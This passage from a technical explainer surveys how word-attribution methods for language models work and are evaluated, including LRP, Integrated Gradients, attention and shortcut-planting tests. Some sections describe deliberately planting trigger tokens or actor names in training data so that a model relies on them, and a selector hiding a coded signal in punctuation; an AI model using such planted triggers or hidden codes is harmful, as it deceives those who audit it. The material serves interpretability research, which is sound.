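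That check can't detect a poor baseline or show whether the points in between mean anything. The point halfway between the embedding of "dreadful" and a list of zeros doesn't correspond to any word, so the model's response to it may have little to do with how it processes English.

### Why the toy scores match

Leave-one-out and gradient times input measure how the model's output changes when starting from the full text, while Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide up the difference in output between the empty text and the full text. In the toy example, this distinction matters more than whether a method removes words or uses gradients.

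The numbers match exactly only because the toy model is simple. With "good" held fixed, its output is a straight line in "not", so the slope at the full text correctly predicts the effect of removing that word. Along the path from the empty text to the full text, each word is on average half present, so each is credited with half of the interaction.

Both matches fail if the last term becomes −3·not²·good. The model still gives the same output for all four possible texts, since 0² is 0 and 1² is 1.

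| Method | Original: not, good | With not²: not, good |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | −3.5, −1.0 | −3.5, −1.0 |
| Gradient times input | −3.5, −1.0 | −6.5, −1.0 |
| Shapley values | −2.0, +0.5 | −2.0, +0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −2.0, +0.5 | −2.5, +1.0 |

The gradient scores changed because they depend on how the model responds to half a "not", which no text contains. The outputs of real models curve in far more complicated ways, and training on real texts does little to control how those models respond to partial words.

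### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards from the output, but it passes down shares of the output instead of slopes. According to *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), it began as a way of finding which pixels mattered to an image classifier. The output is the total relevance, and each layer distributes what it receives over the layer below without changing the total. This is the conservation rule:

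$$f(x) = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} \quad \text{for every layer } l$$

In an ordinary layer, unit $j$ adds up contributions $z_{ij}$ from the units below. The usual way to distribute its relevance is the epsilon rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj} + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_k z_{kj}\right)}\,R_j$$

A unit that supplied a third of the sum gets a third of the relevance. The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The whole calculation takes one forward and one backward pass.

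The transformer, the design behind BERT, Llama and most other current language models, needs further rules because of a step called attention. At each position the model computes attention weights, which are positive numbers that add up to one, for the tokens it can draw on. It then adds up those tokens' value vectors in proportion to the weights:

$$o = \sum_i \lambda_i v_i$$

Both the weight $\lambda_i$ and the value $v_i$ depend on the text, so a method needs a rule for dividing the relevance of their product between them. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identifies attention as one of the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the values. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat and colleagues (2024) instead split the relevance equally and trace the weights' half back to the tokens that determined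 them. They tested this on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5, as well as on image models.

Equal splitting gives −2.0 to "not" and +0.5 to "good" in the toy model. If "not" worked as an attention weight on "good", CP-LRP would give the whole interaction to "good". The scores would then be −0.5 for "not" and −1.0 for "good", which hides the negation. Yet You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, found that CP-LRP agrees better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP does on BERT for two collections of film reviews. They suspect the cause is the softmax that produces the attention weights. It gives every token some weight even when none matters, and AttnLRP then spreads relevance over them all. The result favours CP-LRP only if leave-one-out is a good standard, and leave-one-out misses words that duplicate each other.

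A more basic failure is that LRP's scores depend on how a programmer wrote the calculation, as You and colleagues demonstrate with 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. Equal splitting gives the three numbers scores of 6, 6 and 12 if the product is computed as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it is computed as 2 × (3 × 4). The toy model has the same problem. Written as −0.5·not + good·(2 − 3·not), it produces the same outputs as before, but "good" now gets −0.5 instead of +0.5, and a relevance of +1.0 goes to the constant 2, which isn't a word.

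LRP also needs a rule for every kind of operation in the model, and some versions have left operations out. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions for transformers skipped part of the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. *Revisiting LRP* finds that existing versions ignore how the model encodes word order, which breaks conservation. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) offers a more general solution by defining rules for the elementary operations that software records as the model runs.

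### Attention weights as explanations

Some displays colour words by attention weight. The model already computes these weights in its forward pass, and they look like measures of importance. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a question-answering model that puts its greatest weight on "garden" in "John travelled to the garden". That weight alone doesn't show that "garden" was crucial to the answer, though a reader might easily conclude that it was.

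A large attention weight on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "garden" also contains information from other words, so a weight on that position isn't a weight on that word alone.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested attention weights on a variety of language tasks. The weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based scores, and very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. They concluded that standard attention doesn't provide meaningful explanations.

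Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests, including a comparison with uniform weights and a measurement of how much the weights vary between training runs. Another test reused frozen attention weights from trained models. Substitute weights that left the prediction intact did poorly on it, which suggests that the original weights carried information the substitutes lacked. This result answers Jain and Wallace's second finding well, since the existence of other weights that would have worked doesn't show that the model ignored its own. But the result doesn't establish that the weights measure each word's importance.

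Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone who wants faithful word scores should use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. This seems the right question for someone choosing a highlight, but the answer depends on whether those other methods are better, and they aren't always. Jantsch and colleagues found that attention averaged over the model beat Integrated Gradients on all three of their tasks with Llama, though only narrowly on film reviews. Attention rollout, which multiplies the weights through successive layers, did much worse than either.

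In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) also found rollout unhelpful on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Rollout often highlighted punctuation, while Integrated Gradients picked out words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". But Kancharla judged the highlights by eye, so this is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness.

The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) predicted that the debate over attention would continue for some time. Researchers have since moved towards scores that combine attention with value vectors and gradients.

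### Models that select their words first

A developer who is training a new model can build the explanation into it. In a select-then-predict model, one network reads the text and chooses some of the words, called the rationale. A second network makes the prediction from those words alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola described such a model in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Training minimises the prediction error plus two penalties:

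$$L\big(f(z \odot x),\,y\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i z_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i |z_i - z_{i-1}|$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if the selector keeps token $i$ and 0 otherwise, $f$ is the predictor, and $y$ is the correct label. The first penalty favours short rationales, and the second favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

The advantage is that the second network, the predictor, is guaranteed to receive only the rationale. If the rationale is "3/10", nothing else in the review reached the predictor. The reader also gets a short selection of words instead of a range of shades.

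The guarantee doesn't cover the selector, which takes in the whole review. The selector could pass on a comma for reviews it classifies as negative from the plot summary, and a full stop for positive ones. The predictor would learn this code and get the labels right, but the rationale wouldn't explain the prediction. The display also doesn't show how the predictor combined the words it received. In the toy model, "not" alone scores below zero, so a strong penalty on length would favour dropping "good".

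Training is also harder, because keeping or dropping a word is a yes-or-no choice and so provides no gradient. Accuracy may fall on texts where many words each contribute a little evidence. The method also can't explain an existing model.

### Methods for generative models

Most chatbots are decoder-only models, which predict each token from the tokens before it. Each backward pass explains one number, so explaining 200 reply tokens separately takes 200 passes, but one pass is enough to explain the reply's summed log-probability. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 target these models.

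Huang and Chan's Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. For the next token's logit, the score of input token $i$ in one layer is

$$H_i = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the entries $c$ of the value vector, and $w_c$ is the slope of the logit with respect to entry $c$ of the attention output. So a token scores highly if the model attends to it and its value vector raises the logit. The method sets $\lambda_i$ to a similarity rescaled to between 0 and 1 instead of the softmax weight, because softmax tends to put nearly all the weight on a few tokens. It then adds up the scores from several layers.

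Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights and on Mistral with 7 billion. On the smaller Llama, it took 0.32 seconds per film review, about a twentieth of the time Integrated Gradients took. In one negative review it highlighted the phrase "very little positive", where other methods tended to highlight "positive" alone. But its formula sets negative scores to zero, so it never shows evidence against a prediction. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers for each model and dataset using the same measures they used to compare methods, which gives Grad-ELLM an advantage in that comparison.

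*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* adds curvature, so that a token can get a high score even where the slope is zero:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much attention and value flow from token $i$ to the token being explained. $S_i$ measures how sharply the log-probability curves as the embedding of $i$ changes, and $I_i$ is the shift in the model's predicted probabilities when a mask replaces $i$. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ were both 0.5 in the main experiments, which covered Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium (14B) and Llama-3.1-70B. The scores have no sign. The formula for $S_i$ uses only the curvature within each token's own embedding, although the paper presents curvature as a way to capture interactions between tokens. In the toy model, that curvature is zero for both words because the whole interaction lies between them.

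The paper reports a large lead for HETA over other methods, partly on measures that Huang and Chan found to favour methods that give many words high scores. Another measure subtracts the irrelevant passage's share of the scores from the relevant passage's share. The shares add up to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 5.10 for Llama. It's hard to know how much better HETA is until someone explains that figure. HETA is also slow on long texts, though splitting 2,048-token inputs into overlapping windows and estimating the curvature with less computation cut the running time by more than half.

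Jantsch and colleagues' method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, needs only one forward and one backward pass. It starts from the vector that represents the predicted token and carries it back through a simplified, linear version of the model. Users can adjust how much of it passes through the value vectors and how much through the quantities that set the attention weights, whereas CP-LRP and AttnLRP each fix this division. The same pass also scores the model's internal parts. Jantsch and colleagues tried the method on six models, from GPT-2 Large to Qwen2.5-32B. They gave up exact completeness to get more stable scores.

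Guide Labs, the company behind *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, changed the training instead. Its Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, so a mask can serve as the baseline for Integrated Gradients. This improves on a baseline of zeros, but it covers only the ends of the path, because training never includes a token that is half masked. The model also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, which splits each logit exactly:

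$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

$\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to the logit of token $y$, and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. Some of the concepts have no human label, so an exact sum can still include parts that nobody can interpret. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in performance is modest, but the approach requires training a model from scratch.

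### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on access, and then on how long the texts are and how many of them need explaining.

| Situation | Where to start | Approximate cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that returns only text | Remove sentences and compare replies | At least one call per sentence | Replies may vary by chance |
| Probabilities available, about 20 words | Leave-one-out, with Shapley values if words repeat or interact | 21 runs, or 2,000 for 100 random orders | Unnatural altered texts |
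| Weights available, short text | Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 gradient computations | Poor baseline |
| Weights available, long text or thousands of texts | Gradient times input or LRP | One forward and one backward pass | Flat regions for gradients, arbitrary rules for LRP |
| New model still to be trained | Select-then-predict | A full training run | Lower accuracy, coded rationales |

To score the sentences of a long text with Integrated Gradients, a program can add up the token scores in each sentence. Completeness ensures that these totals still sum to the change in output. Adding up leave-one-out scores counts interactions between words more than once, so it is better to remove the whole sentence and run the model again. The same test takes only one more run, so it is also worth doing for any few words that a decision depends on, whichever method picked them out.

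## Checking that the scores are true of the model

Nobody knows which words a real model relied on, so its attribution scores can't be checked against a correct answer. People can mark the words that justify the label, but the model may have used others, so agreement with people measures how plausible the scores look. A team can instead alter the text and see how the output changes, or train a model to rely on words the team has chosen.

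### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two removal tests that researchers still use. Both treat the top-scored words of a text as the explanation. Comprehensiveness is how far the probability of the predicted class falls when those words go. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words stay:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r) \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

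Here $m(x)$ is the probability of the predicted class for the full text $x$, and $r$ is the set of top-scored words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. (The name "sufficiency" is unfortunate, since a low number means that the words do suffice.)

For the toy model's "not good", let the score $v$ be the logit for "positive" minus the logit for "negative". Softmax gives "negative" a probability of 0.82 for the full text, 0.12 for "good" alone and 0.62 for "not" alone. With "not" as the top word, comprehensiveness is 0.82 − 0.12 = 0.70 and sufficiency is 0.82 − 0.62 = 0.20. If "good" were the top word, the two numbers would swap, so both tests correctly rank "not" above "good".

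But the tests use only the order of the scores. Leave-one-out gives "not" a score of −3.5 and "good" a score of −1.0, while their Shapley values are −2.0 and +0.5. Both methods rank "not" first, so both get the same test results, 0.70 and 0.20. Neither test can help a team decide whether to colour "good" as positive or negative.

A longer text needs a cut-off, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They also ran the tests with random scores, because the size of a drop depends on the model as well as the explanation. On film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.19, gradients 0.14, attention weights 0.13 and random scores 0.06. Attention agreed best with the words people had marked, while LIME did barely better than random scores. A team that chose its method by how sensible the highlights looked would have chosen attention, even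 though LIME had higher comprehensiveness.

Random scores can be hard to beat. On e-SNLI, a collection of short sentence pairs, random scores had a better sufficiency than attention (0.49 against 0.58, where lower is better).

Jantsch and colleagues run the same two tests, which they call disruption and recovery, on models such as Llama and Qwen. They replace the embeddings of the chosen tokens with zeros and measure how the probability of the correct next token changes.

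### Why removal tests can mislead

Removal tests, like removal methods, create unnatural text. If cutting a review down to "3 / 10 dull" lowers the probability, the strange input may be part of the cause.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits faithfulness into two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict what happens when someone alters the input. Validity means the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. Ordinary models don't meet the validity condition for masked or deleted words, so even good agreement is hard to interpret. The paper's remedy is the masked training that produced Steerling-8B. ROAR, an older alternative, retrains the model on the shortened texts, whereas DeYoung and colleagues keep the existing model. The drawback of any retraining, for a team with a finished model, is that it tests a different model.

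Removal tests also favour methods that work by removal. When the explanation is a single word, comprehensiveness is that word's leave-one-out score. Value Zeroing zeroes out one token at a time and records the change. Huang and Chan argue that, in theory, no method should beat it on a test that deletes tokens and measures the change in probability. Their own deletion test counted flipped predictions instead, but Value Zeroing still had the best average on Llama. LIME's lead in *ERASER* may have the same cause.

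Such results are still useful to a moderator who wants to know what the model would do without certain words, because a removal method is the right one for that question. But the test can't show that the method is better for other purposes. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) point out in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that researchers had tried several substitutes for the missing answer key, including human judgement, gradients and changes in probability, and had recommended different methods as a result.

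### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan found a third problem, in a softer version of the removal tests. This version replaces the cut-off with probabilities, keeping each token with a probability equal to its score (on a scale from 0 to 1) and zeroing out the embeddings of the tokens it drops. Soft sufficiency measures how much closer the output is to the original than it would be with an input of all zeros. Soft comprehensiveness uses the scores as the probabilities of dropping tokens instead.

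A method that gives high scores to nearly everything keeps most of the text, so the output stays close to the original. On IMDB reviews with the eight-billion-weight Llama, random scores came second out of eight methods, keeping 80 words on average compared with 8 for Value Zeroing.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise every score to a power $\alpha$, which they choose separately for each method and text so that the average probability of keeping a token equals a fixed target $\pi$:

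$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Suppose one method gives "not" and "good" scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.1. The first keeps 1.5 words on average and the second only 0.5. For a target average score of one half, we raise the first method's scores to a power of about 2.7, which gives 0.75 and 0.25, and the second's to a power of about 0.46, which gives 0.65 and 0.35. Both methods now keep one word on average. They differ only in how much higher they score "not" than "good", which is what the test should measure.

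Huang and Chan repeat this for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve. The table gives soft sufficiency on the IMDB reviews before and after the correction. Higher is better, but the two score columns are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters.

| Method | Words kept before correction | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
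| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT (a relative of gradient times input) | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The correction moves random scores from second place to last, attention from seventh to first, and Value Zeroing from last to second. Most of the original differences came from the amount of text. The remaining differences are small, with the best method only 0.052 above random.

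Across five datasets, no method clearly leads on corrected sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, has the best average on corrected comprehensiveness for both Llama and Mistral. But the Llama average depends heavily on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Scores on BoolQ range from about 1.6 to 2.4, while nearly all the other scores are below 0.8. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth, behind Value Zeroing, attention and DeepLIFT. If the model's attention weights are frozen during the test, it drops to seventh of nine even with BoolQ included.

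Random scores also did well, with the highest corrected comprehensiveness on short film-review sentences with Mistral. In general, the methods beat random scores only when the target was above one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order. But nearly all the methods beat random scores on average in simpler tests that delete words or add them back in order of score. A team that reports only one of these tests could make the same method look good or useless, depending on which it chose.

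### Planting a shortcut

A test with a known answer avoids some of these difficulties. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* tries to build one by joining a passage from a story to a science passage that contains the answer to a question. Integrated Gradients got a negative result on all four models, meaning it gave more weight to the story than to the science passage. However, one question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, which a model may well be able to answer without the passage. So the paper establishes where the evidence is, but it doesn't show that the model used it.

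Bastings and colleagues closed this gap by training models to rely on particular tokens and then checking that they did. They used three collections of texts: SST2, which has short film-review sentences, IMDB, and Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. They planted three kinds of shortcut:

- With a single token, one new symbol marks class 0 and another marks class 1.
- With a token in context, those symbols predict the class only if a third symbol is also present.
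- With an ordered pair, both symbols are present, and whichever comes first gives the class.

The two-token shortcuts imitate real ones. In "3 out of 10", the "3" means little alone, and the order matters.

To plant an ordered pair, a program picked a random text from the original data, chose an order for the two symbols, inserted them at random positions no more than 50 tokens apart, and set the label to match the order. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. The symbols appeared nowhere in the original data, so no original text contradicted the rule. For the two-token shortcuts, the program also put single symbols into some of the original texts without changing their labels. This kept the model from treating any text with a strange symbol as a special case.

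Bastings and colleagues then trained one model on the original data and another on the enlarged data, and tested both on new texts in which only the shortcut predicted the label. The model trained with the shortcut got at least 99.7% right in every case, and the other model got 50%, which is chance. These results show that the shortcut was both necessary and sufficient to predict the labels of these texts. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the altered models were still normal classifiers in other respects.

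The score for each attribution method was precision, the share of planted tokens among its top-ranked tokens. The test looked at the top token for the single-token shortcut and the top two for the others. The models were BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text one word after another. These are the results for IMDB:

| Method | LSTM: single, context, pair | BERT: single, context, pair |
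|---|---|---|
| Grad-L2 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.52 | 0.99, 0.87, 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00, 0.35, 0.81 | 0.59, 0.35, 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 1.00, 0.71, 0.79 | 0.99, 0.62, 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00, 0.66, 0.80 | 0.99, 0.77, 0.71 |

Grad-L2 was the best method for BERT, where it reached 0.99 or more on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but on the LSTM it usually found only one of two planted tokens. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut in the LSTM but only 29% to 59% of them in BERT.

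Scores also depended on the task. With the LSTM and a single token, Grad-L2 scored 0.95 on SST2 and 1.00 on IMDB but 0.37 on the toxic comments. A perfect score on single tokens did not reliably predict performance on harder shortcuts, as the results for gradient times input in the LSTM column show.

Minor settings affected precision as much as the choice of method did. Averaging the gradient's entries instead of taking its length cut precision on BERT from nearly 1 to between 0.34 and 0.46. For single tokens in SST2, changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zeros to masks raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71, while increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

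A team with a BERT classifier can still use these results directly, but for other models they are mostly of historical interest. Plain gradients did badly in Jantsch and colleagues' tests on Llama, and Huang and Chan found no single best method on Llama or Mistral, including a Llama with 70 billion weights. Those tests removed words instead of planting them, so their results are only roughly comparable to these, but nothing in them supports choosing Grad-L2 for a large generative model because it worked on BERT.

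Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, criticised planted symbols as an extreme case. They instead used actors' names in IMDB reviews, with one actor for positive reviews and another for negative ones, and trained GPT-2, an early generative model. When only 0.3% of the training reviews contained the shortcut, swapping in the negative actor's name cut accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and swapping in the positive actor's name cut accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When 1% contained it, the model got every review with a misleading name wrong. Even when an actor appeared under the expected label only 80% of the time, accuracy fell by 4 points.

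They also looked for the shortcut inside the model. They recorded certain internal values from a run with the negative actor's name and copied them into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews. So a few parts of the model accounted for much of the effect, and they pushed it towards a label before it had processed the whole review.

These experiments suggest that the original protocol was an easy test. Its planted examples made up a sixth of the training data, and the models followed the planted rule almost without exception. A real shortcut may come from a few dozen texts and influence the prediction without deciding it. An attribution method that reliably finds the planted shortcuts may still miss real ones like this.

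### When methods disagree

Two methods often give different scores to the words behind the same prediction. In an example from Bastings and colleagues, a BERT model classified a film-review sentence containing the name "eastwood". Grad-L2 gave "eastwood" the highest score, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on names to classify reviews couldn't tell from these scores whether it had done so here.

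Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how common this is. They interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees cared about which features came top, in what order and with what sign. They mostly ignored the sizes of the scores, since different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures for the top $k$ features:

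- Feature agreement is the share of top features that both lists contain.
- Rank agreement is the share that both lists contain in the same position.
- Sign agreement is the share that both lists contain with the same sign.

For "not good" with $k = 2$, leave-one-out and Shapley values have a feature agreement and a rank agreement of 1, but a sign agreement of one half, because the two methods give "good" opposite signs.

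Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, using each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was under 0.1. This figure overstates the disagreement, because rank agreement counts only words that hold the same position in both lists. Two lists of the same 11 words score zero if one has its last word moved to the top. Feature agreement, the share of words the lists have in common, is closer to what a person looking at highlights would notice. It reached 0.61 for gradients and gradient times input, compared with about 0.25 for two random lists, but these two methods use the same gradient, so they should agree fairly well.

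Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, as leave-one-out and Shapley values do on "good". A developer still has to choose one, and few seem to have a good way to do it. In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people experienced with these methods. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

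Agreement between methods doesn't prove that they are accurate either, since they can all miss the same thing. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used pairs of texts that differed in a known way to test attribution on features inside a language model, which are patterns of internal activity that people can often name. The methods were fairly good at recovering sentiment that the researchers had inserted (AUROC 0.792), but hardly better than guessing for sentiment that they had deleted (0.520). The same limitation is more obvious with word highlights. If a model predicts "negative" partly because a review contains no praise, the missing praise can't be highlighted.

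### What a score cannot guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method in a large family always works, so testing more of them on more models won't find one that does. The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and a method belongs to it if it is complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear means that if the model just adds up one function per input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

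The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary over a range around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that range.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way near the input and in a different, simple way further off. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now suppose that a user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves near the input. For example, the output may rise or fall as the input increases. The user has only the score to go on. Let specificity be the chance of a correct answer when the first behaviour is the true one, and sensitivity the chance when the second is, each for the least favourable model. For any rule that the user might follow,

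$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss gives one half plus one half, so no rule can guarantee anything better than guessing.

The reason is that completeness ties a score to the model's behaviour at the baseline, which may be far from the text in question. A small change to the toy model shows how this works:

$$v' = -0.5\cdot\text{not} + 1\cdot\text{good} - 2\cdot\text{not}\cdot\text{good}$$

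The new model differs from the old one only in how it scores "good" on its own. It still scores "not good" at −1.5 and "not" at −0.5, so removing "good" from "not good" has the same effect in both models. Yet the Shapley value and the Integrated Gradients score of "good" both fall from +0.5 to 0. A reader would conclude that "good" is a positive word in the old model and irrelevant in the new one.

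The theorem covers inputs that vary continuously, as embeddings do. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to hold also for discrete inputs that can take more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it, but the example shows that the difficulty remains.

This result is about the worst case, which training doesn't deliberately produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, and checked the scores against the effect of small changes to the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no better than guessing on images. They didn't test text models, but in Bastings and colleagues' tests on text, Integrated Gradients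 often found planted tokens far more reliably than chance. This is compatible with the theorem, which shows that success isn't guaranteed but doesn't rule it out for particular models.

If the model is linear, almost any method gives the right answer. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes to the input. In all other cases, the user can test the model directly by running it on altered inputs. This can take many runs, and in one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples, checking whether a model is sensitive to any of ten features takes about 20,000. Text often needs far fewer, since checking a single rating such as "3/10" takes one extra run.

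### A checking routine

A team that can retrain its model can check a method in six steps.

1. Write down the question, such as "Does the model rely on ratings?", and fix the output, the baseline and the number of highlighted words before looking at any results.
2. Plant a shortcut that resembles the suspected fault in a copy of the training data. For film ratings, an ordered pair of new symbols is a good choice. Train a copy of the model on this data. Then repeat the exercise with something subtler, such as an ordinary name in 0.3% to 1% of the texts.
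3. Confirm that the copy uses the symbols. It should get nearly everything right on texts where only the shortcut predicts the label, the original model should be at chance on them, and both should do equally well on ordinary texts. For the name, swap it for a neutral one and count how many predictions change.
4. Measure how often each method puts the planted words on top. With 200 test texts, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about six points. Keep the method and settings that do best.
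5. Return to the real model and measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Remove the same number of words for every method, and include random scores. Drop any method that doesn't beat them.
6. Test the suspicion itself by editing real texts. Change "3/10" to "8/10", leave the rest alone and see whether the prediction flips.

A team that can reach its model only through a paid interface has to skip the planting and rely on the last two steps.

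A method that passes has found one kind of shortcut in a copy of the model. The original has different weights, and its shortcuts may be weaker or spread over more words. Some shortcuts are not words; for example, a model that compares two sentences may rely on how many words they share. Bastings and colleagues doubt that anyone could spot even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlights. The routine also starts from a fault that the team already suspects, so it does not show whether people would notice an unexpected one.

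## Showing the scores: misreading and mental effort

A score that passes all of these checks can still mislead, because people have to judge it from the colour of the text. Readers may misjudge how dark a word is, or ignore a highlighted slash because it seems a silly reason for a prediction. Reading the colours also takes effort that they could have put into reading the review.

### How people read the colours

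Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people interpret a highlight's scores correctly. They recruited 50 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each of them 150 short sentences from online reviews. Red shading supposedly marked how much each word had mattered to a model that classified the sentence as positive or negative. For one randomly chosen word per sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important it had been to the model, giving 7,500 ratings in total.

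A program picked the shades at random instead of taking them from a model, with a new set for each participant, so long words were no more likely to be dark than short ones. If people rated long words higher than short words of the same shade, the difference had to come from the readers. This let the researchers look for misreading without deciding the correct rating for any word. They fitted a statistical model that treats each rating as a sum of curves, one for each factor such as shade or word length, and allows for people who rate everything high.

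Shade had by far the largest effect, so the display mostly worked. Five other factors also changed the ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings up to a length of about eight letters, after which ratings fell again. Schuff and colleagues suspect that the rise came from the larger area of colour behind a longer word.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences.
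- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral words of the same shade.
- A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker.

The fourth effect matters most to a developer looking for shortcuts. It suggests that people partly rated what would have mattered to them if they had been judging the review themselves. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important. Discounting the highlight was fairly reasonable, since highlights can be wrong and these meant nothing. But a reader who discounts every odd-looking highlight will miss the faults that highlights are supposed to reveal.

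Participants' comments also show how they used the colours. One counted four levels of red in a sentence, placed the word third and rated it 3. Others treated a very pale shade as no colour, and one of them concluded that the model probably hadn't noticed the word.

Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. In the first, 25 German speakers gave 3,750 ratings of sentences that a model had supposedly checked for factual accuracy. In the second, 60 new participants rated English review sentences with real Integrated Gradients scores. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings of ordinary highlights.

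| Factor | English, random scores | German, random scores | English, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Order of presentation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shade compared with the other words | Yes | No | Yes |
| The word's own sentiment | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
| Position, capital letters, grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

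Only word length distorted the ratings in all three studies. In German its effect levelled off at about 15 letters, probably because German words are longer. A "no" in the table is weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter, because the German study was small and the third study split its 9,000 ratings among three displays. The factors that appear only once are less certain, although the effect of capitals makes sense in German, which capitalises every noun.

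### Bars and corrected colours

The other two displays in the third study were attempts to fix the problem. One replaced the colours with bars. Each word, long or short, had the same amount of space for its bar, with the top of the space marking a score of 1 and the bottom a score of 0.

The other display kept the colours but adjusted them. A program used the results of the first study to predict how much people would overrate or underrate each word. It then lightened or darkened the words step by step to reduce the predicted error. For the sentence "Horrible service." it removed the predicted error completely.

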